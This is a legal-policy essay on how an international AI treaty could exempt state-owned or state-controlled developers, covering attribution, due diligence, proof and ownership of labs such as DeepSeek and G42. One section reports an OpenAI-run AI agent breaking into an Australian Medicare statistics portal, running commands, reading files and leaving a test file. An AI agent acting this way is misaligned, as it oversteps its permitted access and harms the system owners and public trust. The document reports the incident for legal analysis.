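**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for armies or state laboratories. Each party promises never to develop or produce chemical weapons, and must forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing so. The exceptions cover purposes such as medicine, industry and protection against chemical attack, with limits on types and quantities. A state may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and only for permitted purposes. A similar AI treaty would apply to a ministry's copy of a model as fully as to the public chatbot.

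MARPOL can exempt warships and still cover most pollution from ships, because most of it comes from commercial shipping. A chemical weapons ban that exempted armies would prohibit little, since they are the main potential users. How much state activity an AI treaty could exempt and still be effective likewise depends on how much of the danger its drafters expect to come from states.

### Draft treaties on advanced AI

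The most detailed published drafts of an AI treaty mostly follow the approach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI. The institute is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft says that it was written by people who are not well versed in international law and that its numbers are guesses.

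The draft contains no exemption for states, their armed forces or the systems they own. Each party promises not to conduct training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, or post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³, and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Any permitted run of more than 10²² operations must be reported in advance to a new international agency, whoever carries it out. The agency's executive council can authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote, but these are for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

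Suppose the company in the example used 5 × 10²³ operations to train its model, which the draft allows if the agency does not object. The defence ministry then wants to use another 2 × 10²³ operations to adapt its copy to intelligence reports. The draft forbids this, even on the ministry's own computers, because it exceeds the limit for post-training. The ministry could carry out a smaller adaptation of 5 × 10²² operations, but it would have to give the agency's staff supervised access to all the data. The draft includes protections against copying and disclosure, and the agency would consider national security when choosing how to monitor a group of chips. However, a ministry that withheld its intelligence reports could still lose permission for the run.

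Attribution would still matter under this draft, but less than under one with a state-owner exemption, because the same limits apply to public and private runs. If officials controlled a secret run above the limit, the state would have broken its promise not to conduct one, whereas if a company hid the run from the government, the state could argue that it had not permitted it. The draft seems to provide for such cases, since it requires a party that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it.

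*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar agreement, with room for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The main threats it identifies include countries that stay out and covert state-backed projects inside member countries. An exemption for state owners would make some of those projects legal, so their governments would no longer need to hide them.

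Most other proposals would also regulate models above a threshold of training computation, according to a review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations and would apply equally to a ministry and a start-up. Several proposals favour a joint international laboratory, rather than a national one, for the largest permitted runs. The review also covers a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for governing civilian AI, which excludes military AI on the basis of its use rather than its owner.

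Researchers wrote these drafts without needing the consent of defence ministries, but the Council of Europe's negotiators had to get governments to agree. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* lists national security, defence and the obligations of private companies among the most divisive questions in those negotiations. The negotiators settled on exceptions for both security and defence. Governments have accepted inspections of military sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they had agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether. Many governments want advanced AI for their armed forces, so they would probably ask for some exemption in a treaty that limited it.

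## Must a state that claims a developer as its own answer for what it does?

A state that exempts a developer from an AI treaty in effect tells the other parties that the developer belongs to the state. If one of the developer's systems later causes harm abroad, the state may prefer to call the developer a private company. International law makes this reversal harder but does not rule it out, and the outcome depends largely on what the state said and when.

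### The two phases of the Tehran case

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The leading example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, which the International Court of Justice (1980) divided into two phases.

In the first phase, militants overran the embassy in about three hours and took its staff hostage, and no police or soldiers intervened. The Court did not attribute the attack to Iran, because the militants had no official status and the evidence did not show that any state organ had given them the task. Three days earlier, Iran's religious leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had urged students to step up their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the Court considered this too general to authorise the seizure of an embassy. He reportedly telephoned the militants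 that evening to congratulate them, but the Court found that this did not change the independent character of their attack.

Iran was still responsible for its own failure to protect the embassy. The Court pointed out that the authorities had stepped in on other occasions. In February 1979 they quickly freed the ambassador and his staff from an earlier group of attackers, and two days after the November seizure they got militants out of the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah. The Court concluded that Iran's inaction was due to more than negligence or a lack of means.

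The second phase began when Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States. Other Iranian authorities endorsed and followed the policy. The Court held that this decision turned the continuing occupation and detention into acts of the Iranian state.

The International Law Commission used the case to distinguish adopting conduct from approving it. Governments often express approval of what private people do without taking responsibility for it. A state can also adopt conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets, as long as it accepts responsibility. It can do so by words or actions, but the adoption must be "clear and unequivocal". If the adoption is also unqualified, the Commission saw good reason to treat the conduct as the state's from the start. In an arbitration over lighthouses, for example, Greece had to answer for a breach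 of contract that Crete had begun as an autonomous Ottoman territory, partly because Greece had endorsed and continued the breach after acquiring the island.

A minister who praises a laboratory's new model is therefore only approving of it. If the laboratory's AI agent has copied files from a foreign government and the minister orders the laboratory to keep them for the intelligence services, that order is much closer to what Iran did in the second phase.

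### What does "this developer is ours" commit a state to?

Article 11 would rarely make a state responsible for a later incident just because it had claimed an exemption. The rule covers conduct that a state identifies and acknowledges afterwards, and a state that claims a company as its own in January cannot yet identify a break-in that happens in June. The rule might still apply to conduct that came before the claim. If a government told its treaty partners that it had developed a model which a company had already trained, it would arguably adopt that training as its own act.

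The claim might also count as an admission. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice gave particular weight to officials' statements that acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own state. An exemption claim serves the state's interests when the state makes it, so its details could be stronger evidence than the claim itself. For example, if the notice said that named officials approved every training run, a claimant could ask to see the approvals.

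The Court has also been reluctant to treat political statements as admissions. In the Bosnian Genocide case, Bosnia relied on a 2005 declaration in which the government of Serbia and Montenegro condemned the killings at Srebrenica. The Court regarded the declaration as political and not intended as an admission.

A public promise can bind a state more firmly. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. French leaders then announced that the 1974 tests would be the last of that kind, and the Court held that these statements bound France. Such a promise needs no particular form, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return. But the state must have intended to be bound, and the Court narrowly interprets statements that would limit a state's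 freedom of action. A state would probably bind itself by saying "We will answer for this developer's conduct," but "This developer is ours" only describes a relationship.

Even without a promise, estoppel may stop a state from going back on a position that another state has relied on. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the Court required that the position be clear and consistent, and that another state have relied on it to its detriment. Treaty partners who gave up inspections because of an exemption claim could make a good argument on both points. But estoppel holds a state only to what it said, so a government that claimed an exemption because it owned 60% of a company could later deny, without contradicting itself, that it had controlled anything the company did.

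The wording of the claim would therefore matter a great deal. These results are inferences from the general rules:

| What the state tells its treaty partners | Likely effect if the developer later causes harm |
|---|---|
| "A statute has made this laboratory part of the ministry" | If the statute exists, the laboratory's official conduct is the state's under Article 4 |
| "Our officials control the training of this model" | Some evidence of control over the training, which the state may be estopped from denying |
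| "We own 60% of this company" | Very little, because ownership alone does not make conduct the state's |
| "We accept responsibility for everything this company does" | Probably a binding promise |

### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent had the task of researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions without an account or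 password.

The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or login details, or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until 19 September. The government then made it public, as Coker (2026) reported on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access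 to Australian government websites "during internal training and evaluation".

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded by stressing the need for global AI safeguards (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). His department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* (PM&C) found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within a fixed time.

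On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted a recommendation to consider changing the criminal law. One suggested offence would apply to a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Prime Minister Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. These measures are directed at AI companies, not at the United States.

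### Australia's case if OpenAI is private

The agent's conduct is almost certainly not attributable to the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and no published account suggests that American officials ordered or supervised the run. OpenAI's defence contract does not change this, because the agent was researching medical spending in OpenAI's own tests.

Australia would therefore have to show that the United States had failed in its own duty of due diligence. The usual starting point is the Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, takes two conditions from the judgment.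 The state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action could prevent or reduce it. A state does not have this knowledge merely because the source of the harm is on its territory.

For cyber operations, a UN group of government experts said in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is "aware or has been notified in good faith". It should then take appropriate and feasible steps to investigate and stop the activity, but it need not monitor all activity on its networks. The experts were explaining a voluntary norm, and UNIDIR notes that governments still disagree about whether due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace.

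On this approach, Australia's case is weak. The agent broke in between about four and five in the morning, and OpenAI's security team may not have known about it for weeks. If American officials did not know either, they had no chance to stop it.

The 2025 climate opinion supports a better argument, because it concerns what states must do before harm occurs. The International Court of Justice described due diligence as a duty to make proper efforts, not to guarantee a result. States must take appropriate measures, including rules for private operators, and must enforce them. Which measures are appropriate depends on the seriousness of the risk, the available science and the state's means, and scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay. Australia could argue that a country with the world's leading AI companies should not have let them test agents on the open internet without binding safety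 rules.

The United States would reply that the Court was discussing significant harm to the environment, whereas this was a minor intrusion into a statistics website. It could also point to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which OpenAI and other companies agreed to controls that keep their models from hacking other systems. But the accord is voluntary and came three months after the breach, so it is weak evidence that the United States had done enough by June. It is better evidence that the United States now knows of the danger, which would make it harder for the government to plead ignorance after a second breach of the same kind, especially if Australia had formally notified it of the first.

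Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a much broader duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a state should not delay measures to prevent irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Even if they are right, their argument would help Australia only if a court saw the Medicare breach as an early sign of that larger danger.

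*From Compute to Coercion*, an abstract for a law conference, proposes that a state could carry out a duty of this kind by regulating the companies that supply computing power. These companies might have to identify their customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activities and sometimes cut off access. Such rules could have given American officials a source of information besides OpenAI. However, a supplier may be able to see that a customer is running thousands of agents but not what any one of them is doing.

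### Australia's case if the United States had claimed OpenAI

Now suppose that an AI treaty had been in force, with Australia and the United States among its parties. This invented treaty requires each party to keep AI agents out of other countries' government computers and to report any breach within three days, but it exempts "AI systems developed or operated by a Party". Suppose also that in January 2026 the United States told the other parties that OpenAI's systems were exempt because it developed them through the company.

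Estoppel would be Australia's best argument on attribution. Australia could say it dropped a request to inspect OpenAI because of the American claim, and that inspectors might have noticed agents running without the usual safeguards. The United States might answer that it had claimed to develop OpenAI's systems, not to operate them. That answer is weak here because OpenAI described the run as training and evaluation, which are part of development. It would be stronger if a paying customer had sent the agent to the portal.

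Australia's argument would also be weaker if it had rejected the American claim from the start. It could hardly say it had believed the claim, although it could still complain that it had lost an inspection because of the claim.

If Congress had made OpenAI a state organ to qualify for the exemption, Australia would not need to rely on estoppel. Article 4 would attribute the company's official conduct to the United States, and Article 7 would do so even if the agent had gone beyond its task.

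The American reaction to the breach could matter too. If the United States ordered the non-public files kept for American use, it would probably adopt as its own at least the keeping of the files, and arguably the taking of them as well. It would not adopt the agent's conduct by expressing regret, or by merely refusing to let Australian investigators into OpenAI's offices.

The claim would also help Australia argue that the state breached its duty of due diligence, an argument that does not require attributing the agent's conduct to anyone. A government that says it develops a company's systems cannot easily argue that it did not know what they were doing. The government would also have kept out the inspectors who might have warned it.

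Australia would still have to prove a breach, and the exemption would make that harder. The United States' statement exempting OpenAI's systems would help Australia with attribution, but it would also remove the treaty's duties to keep those systems' agents out of foreign computers and to report break-ins. Those are the duties that the agent's conduct would otherwise have most clearly violated.

General international law would still apply, but it is not very strict about this kind of intrusion. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a state can violate another's sovereignty by damaging its computers or interfering with governmental functions, but spying is not unlawful in itself. The British government denies that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. The agent read some files and left a small one behind, apparently without disrupting anything, so Australia might lose the case even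 if it proved attribution.

If Australia proved a breach, it could ask for an acknowledgement or apology, and for compensation for costs such as investigating and repairing the portal. OpenAI's own apology would not settle a claim against the United States.

### No exemption without responsibility

Drafters could close much of this gap by making accepted responsibility a condition of the exemption. A clause might read as follows:

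> A Party may exempt a developer only if the Party accepts responsibility for the developer's conduct as its own. It must report any serious incident involving an exempt system and pay for any damage the system causes abroad.

The law of immunity offers a precedent for holding a state responsible for a developer it claims as its own. In Djibouti v. France (2008), the International Court of Justice considered whether two senior Djiboutian officials were immune from French criminal proceedings. It said that a state which tells a foreign court that its organs are immune is assuming responsibility for any wrongful act they committed in the matter. An exemption from an AI treaty is similar, because the state is asking others to give up their usual powers over someone it claims as its own. But the Court had particular acts in mind, whereas a state that exempts a developer would be accepting responsibility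 for acts that have not happened yet. This is a good reason to require an express promise rather than infer one. If the treaty listed exempt developers, the state could make the promise when it added a name.

The second sentence of the clause, which sets the duties to report and to pay, is at least as important as the first. Without the duty to report, other countries might never learn of an incident. Australia found out about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it. Without the duty to pay, a state could accept responsibility and then point out that it had breached no obligation. Space law already has a similar rule on payment. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union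 agreed to pay 3 million Canadian dollars.

A condition like this would mainly deter governments from exempting companies with large commercial businesses. A state that exempted all of OpenAI would be promising to pay for the mistakes of AI agents working for customers around the world. It would have good reason to exempt only the models its own officials use, or to make the company agree to reimburse it. States would also have less reason to claim control of a laboratory they did not really supervise, because they would take on the risk of its mistakes.

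The clause would do less to deter a government that expected to avoid paying. Victims may be unable to trace an attack to a secret system, and the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Corfu Channel helps a little with proof, because the Court let a victim state rely more freely on indirect evidence when the other state had exclusive control of the territory where the events took place. A treaty could apply the same approach to the laboratories it exempts and give a court or tribunal power to hear the claims.

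Many governments might still accept these obligations. If a laboratory is truly part of a ministry, the promise of responsibility adds little, because Article 4 already attributes the laboratory's conduct to the state. The duty to pay without proof of a breach is a new burden, but a defence ministry may care far more about secrecy than about paying an occasional claim. Each government would also receive the same promise from its rivals, whose secret systems may worry it more than its own.

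This willingness to pay limits what the condition can achieve, because a rich state could treat compensation as a fee for avoiding inspections. That might be tolerable for incidents like the Medicare breach, but compensation would be of no use after a catastrophe of the kind that Druzin and colleagues fear. A treaty meant to prevent such a catastrophe would have to keep the most dangerous training runs open to inspection even when a state had accepted responsibility for them.

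## How would different exemption clauses sort real AI developers?

The same developer can be exempt under one clause and open to inspection under another. The five clauses compared here are invented, although the first two use the attribution rules and the fourth follows MARPOL's wording on government ships. An AI system would be exempt if:

1. its training is attributable to a state under Article 4, 5 or 8
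2. its training is attributable to a state under those articles, with overall control of the developer also counting as control
3. a state owns more than half of its developer
4. a state owns or operates the system and uses it only for government non-commercial purposes
5. a state has notified the other parties of its developer and accepted responsibility for the developer's conduct

For clause 2, we assume that a tribunal would apply the overall control test to companies, though this is doubtful. For clause 4, we assume that each copy of a model counts separately.

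The table applies the clauses to four real developers and to the invented company that trains an intelligence model ordered by a defence ministry. The answers are inferences from public facts, and a government with better evidence might be able to change some of them.

| Developer and model | 1. Attribution | 2. With overall control | 3. Majority ownership | 4. Government use | 5. Notice and responsibility |
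|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Gov | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Depends: does an agency own or operate the copy? | Depends: has the United States given notice? |
| Technology Innovation Institute: the public Falcon models | Depends: does its founding law make it part of the state? | Depends: its founding law, or the government's part in its research plans | Depends: does it have shares? | Not exempt | Depends: has the United Arab Emirates given notice? |
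| G42: a new commercial model | Depends: did the state use its power to bring about the training? | Depends: do officials help plan its research? | Depends: how large are all the state's stakes together? | Not exempt | Depends: has the United Arab Emirates given notice? |
| DeepSeek: its public models | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Depends: has China given notice? |
| Company with a ministry's order: the ministry's model | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Depends: does the ministry own or operate the model? | Depends: has the ministry's state given notice? |

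### Why a public institute might not be exempt

Clause 3 could fail to exempt the Technology Innovation Institute, even though it is the applied research arm of a government council, because a public institute may have no shares for a state to own. Drafters could fix this by adding bodies that are part of the state to the clause.

A bank or a student can run the public Falcon models, so Clause 4 does not exempt them. A copy that an Abu Dhabi ministry ran for its own paperwork would be exempt, and so would a copy that a French ministry downloaded for the same purpose, because the exemption does not depend on who trained the model.

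This also explains the result for Claude Gov. Anthropic is a private company that trained the model itself, so the first three clauses do not exempt it. If a defence agency runs its own copy, clause 4 exempts that copy. If Anthropic runs the copy on its own servers and the agency only sends it questions, the agency probably does not operate it, so clause 4 exempts the copy only if the agency owns it.

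Clauses 1 and 2 exempt the model of the company with the ministry's order because officials ordered and supervised the training, but clause 3 does not because the company is private. Clause 4 may not cover the training either, since the company owns and runs the cluster, and a model still in training is hardly in government service yet. The ministry would have a better argument if the contract made it the model's owner from the first day.

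G42 has visible ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, but each clause concerns a different tie. Its chairman's post as national security adviser may help to show that officials plan its research, which matters under clause 2 but not clause 3. Clause 3 would have to specify how to count indirect ownership. If a state owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a laboratory, multiplying the stakes gives the state 36% of the laboratory, but the state controls a majority at each level.

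Clause 2 changes what a government has to prove about G42, and perhaps about the institute, from involvement in one training run to involvement in research planning. It does not change any of the firm answers in the table.

### Who owns DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is a private laboratory in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). It took no outside investment until 2026. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June that Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in the first round, which some observers had expected a state-backed chip fund to lead.

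State-backed investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan raised in the second round in October, up from 2% of the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays figures from the news site The Information. These investors included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and a national AI fund.

The second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If state-backed investors have 27% of the partnership, they own a little under 5% of DeepSeek through it. The first round adds well under 1%. Clause 3 would therefore not exempt DeepSeek even if every state-backed investor counted as the state.

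These investors also have little formal power. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the second-round investors have no votes, and neither do most from the first round. Only the national AI fund invested outside Liang's partnership in the first round, so it may have votes, but it put in only about 980 million yuan. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) explains that Liang remains in control because he owns 99% of the firm that manages the partnerships for both rounds.

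DeepSeek's structure reveals a gap in clause 3. A state could own 60% of a laboratory's shares and have no votes, or own 10% and have most of the votes. The clause should count votes if its purpose is to identify laboratories that a state can direct, but shares make more sense if its purpose is to protect public property.

Of the five clauses, only Clause 5 could easily exempt DeepSeek's public models. Accepting responsibility for models that anyone can download would be a large promise, because neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can recall the copies.

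### Is a duty to cooperate an instruction?

Chinese companies have legal duties to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. It also allows intelligence agencies to ask them for necessary help. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or security agencies lawfully seek data to protect national security or investigate a crime.

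An instruction under Article 8 must relate to the particular conduct, so these laws do not put DeepSeek permanently under state instructions, though a government that wanted to exempt the company might argue that they do. The intelligence law applies equally to a bakery, and it no more instructs DeepSeek to train a model than it instructs the bakery to make bread.

Even on a generous reading, the law instructs companies only to cooperate with intelligence work, which does not include training a chatbot for the public.

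A specific demand under these laws could count as an instruction. If a security agency ordered DeepSeek to hand over one user's conversations, the handover would be an act of China. If it ordered DeepSeek to train a model for finding flaws in foreign software, the training would also be an act of China, and clause 1 would exempt the model. In either case, the rest of DeepSeek's work would still be private.

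Article 5 might apply to a different kind of duty, such as a legal duty to carry out surveillance. Chen and colleagues, a group of Chinese and European lawyers, suggest that internet providers may exercise governmental authority when they perform such a duty. On that view, a law that made DeepSeek search all its users' conversations for security threats could make the searches acts of the state. It would not make the training of DeepSeek's model an act of the state.

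A state's power to demand a company's help is only a potential for control, like the American power to cut off aid to the contras. A critic might object that a company has no real independence if it cannot lawfully refuse the state. But the United States can compel companies too, for instance under the Defense Production Act. If such powers were enough, most large companies in both countries would be acting for the state.

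The comparison with the United States has limits because Anthropic could refuse its government in public. A Chinese company that received a secret demand would have to keep quiet about it, so the lack of any known instruction to DeepSeek is rather weak evidence that there has been none. This would be a serious problem for a victim trying to hold China responsible. Under an exemption clause that required China to prove the instruction, the problem would mostly be China's.

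### Who has to prove the exemption?

In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice followed the general rule that a party asserting a fact must prove it. Bosnia wanted the Court to reverse the burden of proof on attribution because its opponent had blacked out parts of the records of its own Supreme Defence Council, which it had classified as a military secret. The Court refused and did not obtain the full records. It observed that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the Yugoslavia tribunal. But it also noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions from the missing passages.

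Inspectors under an AI treaty would rarely have records like the tribunal's, because the state claiming an exemption and its developer would hold most of the evidence.

The general rule seems right to put the burden of proof on a state that says "our officials controlled this training run", since that is a claim of fact. But if another party accuses the state of breaking the treaty by turning inspectors away, the accuser should arguably have to prove every part of the breach, including that no exemption applied.

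The International Law Commission offers some support to each side. It did not write rules on evidence, but it noted that the state alleging a breach normally has to prove it. If the accused state relies on an excuse, such as necessity, that state has to prove the excuse, because it is often the only one that knows the facts. That reason also applies to a secret training run. However, the Commission distinguished excuses from the limits of the obligation itself, and an exemption looks more like a limit.

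Negotiators should therefore put the burden of proof on the claiming state in the treaty itself, rather than expect general law to shift it just because one state has better access to the evidence. Some lawyers have proposed such a shift for cyber operations, but Chen and colleagues did not find it in existing law.

If the claiming state has the burden of proving control, keeping secrets can weaken its claim. It may redact whatever it likes, but the exemption fails if the remaining pages do not show control.

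### How convincing must the evidence be?

Bosnia argued that it only had to show its claims were more likely true than not, because the case concerned treaty breaches. Serbia argued that the proof had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and it applied the same standard to attributing the acts to the state. For the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

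Chen and colleagues list four standards that lawyers commonly distinguish, from the weakest to the strongest:

- prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it
- a preponderance of evidence, which makes the claim more likely than not
- clear and convincing evidence, which makes it highly probable
- proof beyond reasonable doubt, which "fully conclusive" evidence comes close to

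The standard of proof can matter as much as the choice of clause. Suppose a treaty body thinks it 60% likely that officials controlled a run. The model is exempt if the claiming state has to prove control by a preponderance of evidence, but not if it needs clear and convincing evidence. If the inspecting state instead has to prove, by fully conclusive evidence, that officials did not control the run, the model would be exempt even if the body thought control only 10% likely.

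The genocide standard would be a poor choice for most decisions about exemptions. The Court set it high because it was considering whether a state had committed one of the worst crimes in international law. A decision that a model is not exempt means that inspectors may look at it or that the usual limits apply, and involves no accusation of a crime. Requiring the claiming state to meet the genocide standard would also defeat some honest claims, since a ministry's working records usually have gaps.

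Clear and convincing evidence is probably a better standard for a state that claims control. A ministry that ran a project for three months should be able to meet it, but one that only attended a few meetings should not. For clause 3, a preponderance of the evidence would be enough, because share ownership is harder to fake than control.

A treaty body could also use different standards of proof for different steps. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view on cyber operations is that the required proof should rise with the severity of the response. By analogy, prima facie evidence might be enough for inspectors to demand documents. A finding that a state had secretly trained a forbidden model would need much stronger proof, because other states might respond with sanctions or harsher measures.

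### Contracts, minutes and logs

The International Court of Justice prefers evidence produced at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge. It is cautious about material prepared specially for a case and material from a single source. A general's statement that his officers controlled a training run would therefore carry little weight if he wrote it after an inspection had begun.

Contracts show what officials were entitled to do. The ministry's contract lets them decide every two weeks whether the run continues, which is a good start for a claim under clause 1 but does not prove that they used this power.

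**Approval logs** can fill that gap. A twelve-week run would involve about six such decisions. If officials asked questions before most of them, changed one test and once halted the run for two days, they were very likely in control. If they approved every stage within a minute of the request, they were probably signing whatever the engineers sent. Inspectors could check the log against the cluster's records, which should show the computers idle during the two-day halt.

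Board minutes matter most for a company with a state shareholder, such as G42. For clause 2, earlier and later drafts of the research plan might be more useful than the minutes, because they would show whether the plan changed after the officials read it.

Clause 3 needs much less investigation. In November 2026, journalists used company registration records to identify 31 investors in DeepSeek's second funding round, although the company had not published the details. They could not have learned from those records who approved its latest training run.

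Under clause 4, a list of user accounts and payments would often show whether a copy is exempt, since one paying customer outside the government ends its exemption. Clause 5 depends only on the notice, which every party would already have.

A state and a developer that both want an exemption could still forge their logs together. As a partial remedy, the developer could send the treaty body a digital fingerprint of each log every two weeks. A fingerprint is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file, and it changes if someone alters the file. The body would learn nothing about the project from it, but in a later dispute it could check that the log was the original, though not that the log was true when the engineers wrote it.

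Rival governments might obtain other evidence by hacking the laboratory. Chen and colleagues disagree among themselves about using such material outside court. The Chinese members think that states should in principle reject illegally obtained evidence, while the European members think that a state may rely on it but must answer for how it was obtained. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice condemned the British navy's method of collecting evidence in Albanian waters but still relied on the evidence. A treaty that left this question open would encourage some governments to spy on exempt laboratories.

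Accusations alone should count for very little. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice generally gave no weight to the charges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's indictments, but it accepted the tribunal's findings after full trials as highly persuasive. By the same reasoning, a rival's claim that DeepSeek is an arm of the Chinese state proves nothing. The American court's account of Anthropic's dispute with the US government would be much better evidence, because the two sides largely agreed on the facts.

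### When a developer's status changes during a run

A developer may gain or lose an exemption during a training run, which can last for months. The Articles have no rule on this, but the International Law Commission dealt with a similar problem in its commentary on excuses. It cited the International Court of Justice's ruling in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The Court said that necessity does not end a treaty, and that even if it excuses a state for a while, the state's duty to comply revives as soon as the necessity ends.

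By analogy with necessity, a treaty's duties would apply to a training run from the moment its exemption ended, and would not make the earlier training unlawful. The analogy is imperfect, because necessity excuses a state that has not done its duty, whereas an exempt run was never subject to the duty. But it would be odd for an exemption to keep protecting a run after it lapsed, when necessity stops excusing a state once the emergency ends.

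This leaves the question of whether operations used under an exemption count toward a treaty's computing limit once the exemption lapses. Suppose the treaty limits ordinary runs to 10²⁴ operations, and clause 1 exempts a 90-day run because a ministry supervises it. The run uses 3 × 10²² operations a day. After 30 days the officials leave and nobody replaces them, so the exemption lapses. The run has already used 9 × 10²³ operations.

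If the whole run counts towards the limit, the company must stop in a little over three days. If only the training after the officials left counts, it can continue for about 33 more days. It cannot finish the run in either case, because the remaining 60 days would need 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Counting the whole run is the better rule because what a model can do depends on all of its training, including the part that officials supervised. If only the unsupervised part counted, a ministry could supervise the first two-thirds of a run and then leave the company with a model far above the limit.

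The company also could not meet a duty to report the run before it began. The treaty would need a transitional rule, such as a pause and a report within three days, so that an official's change of job did not immediately put a company in breach of the law.

The opposite change, from private to state-supervised, is more suspicious. A company might begin a private run, learn on day 40 that inspectors are coming, and accept a ministry's supervision on day 41. Clause 1 would at most cover the training from then on, but the state would say that inspectors could no longer enter without seeing its secrets. The safest rule is that a run can lose an exemption after it starts but cannot gain one. A ministry that needed to take over a project could still do so, but it would have to let the inspectors finish.

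Ownership can also change during a run. If a state holds 52 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 10 new ones to the public, the state's stake falls to about 47%. Clause 3 would then stop applying, even though the run itself had not changed. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027, but the state owns so little of it that a listing is unlikely to affect its status. For companies closer to the ownership threshold, the treaty could use the state's stake on the day a run begins and apply any later change only to the next run.

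Under clause 5, a state would end an exemption by withdrawing its notice. It should remain responsible for what the developer did while the notice was in force, and for harm from models trained during that time. Otherwise it could keep inspectors out for the whole training run, then avoid responsibility by withdrawing the notice the day before the model's release.
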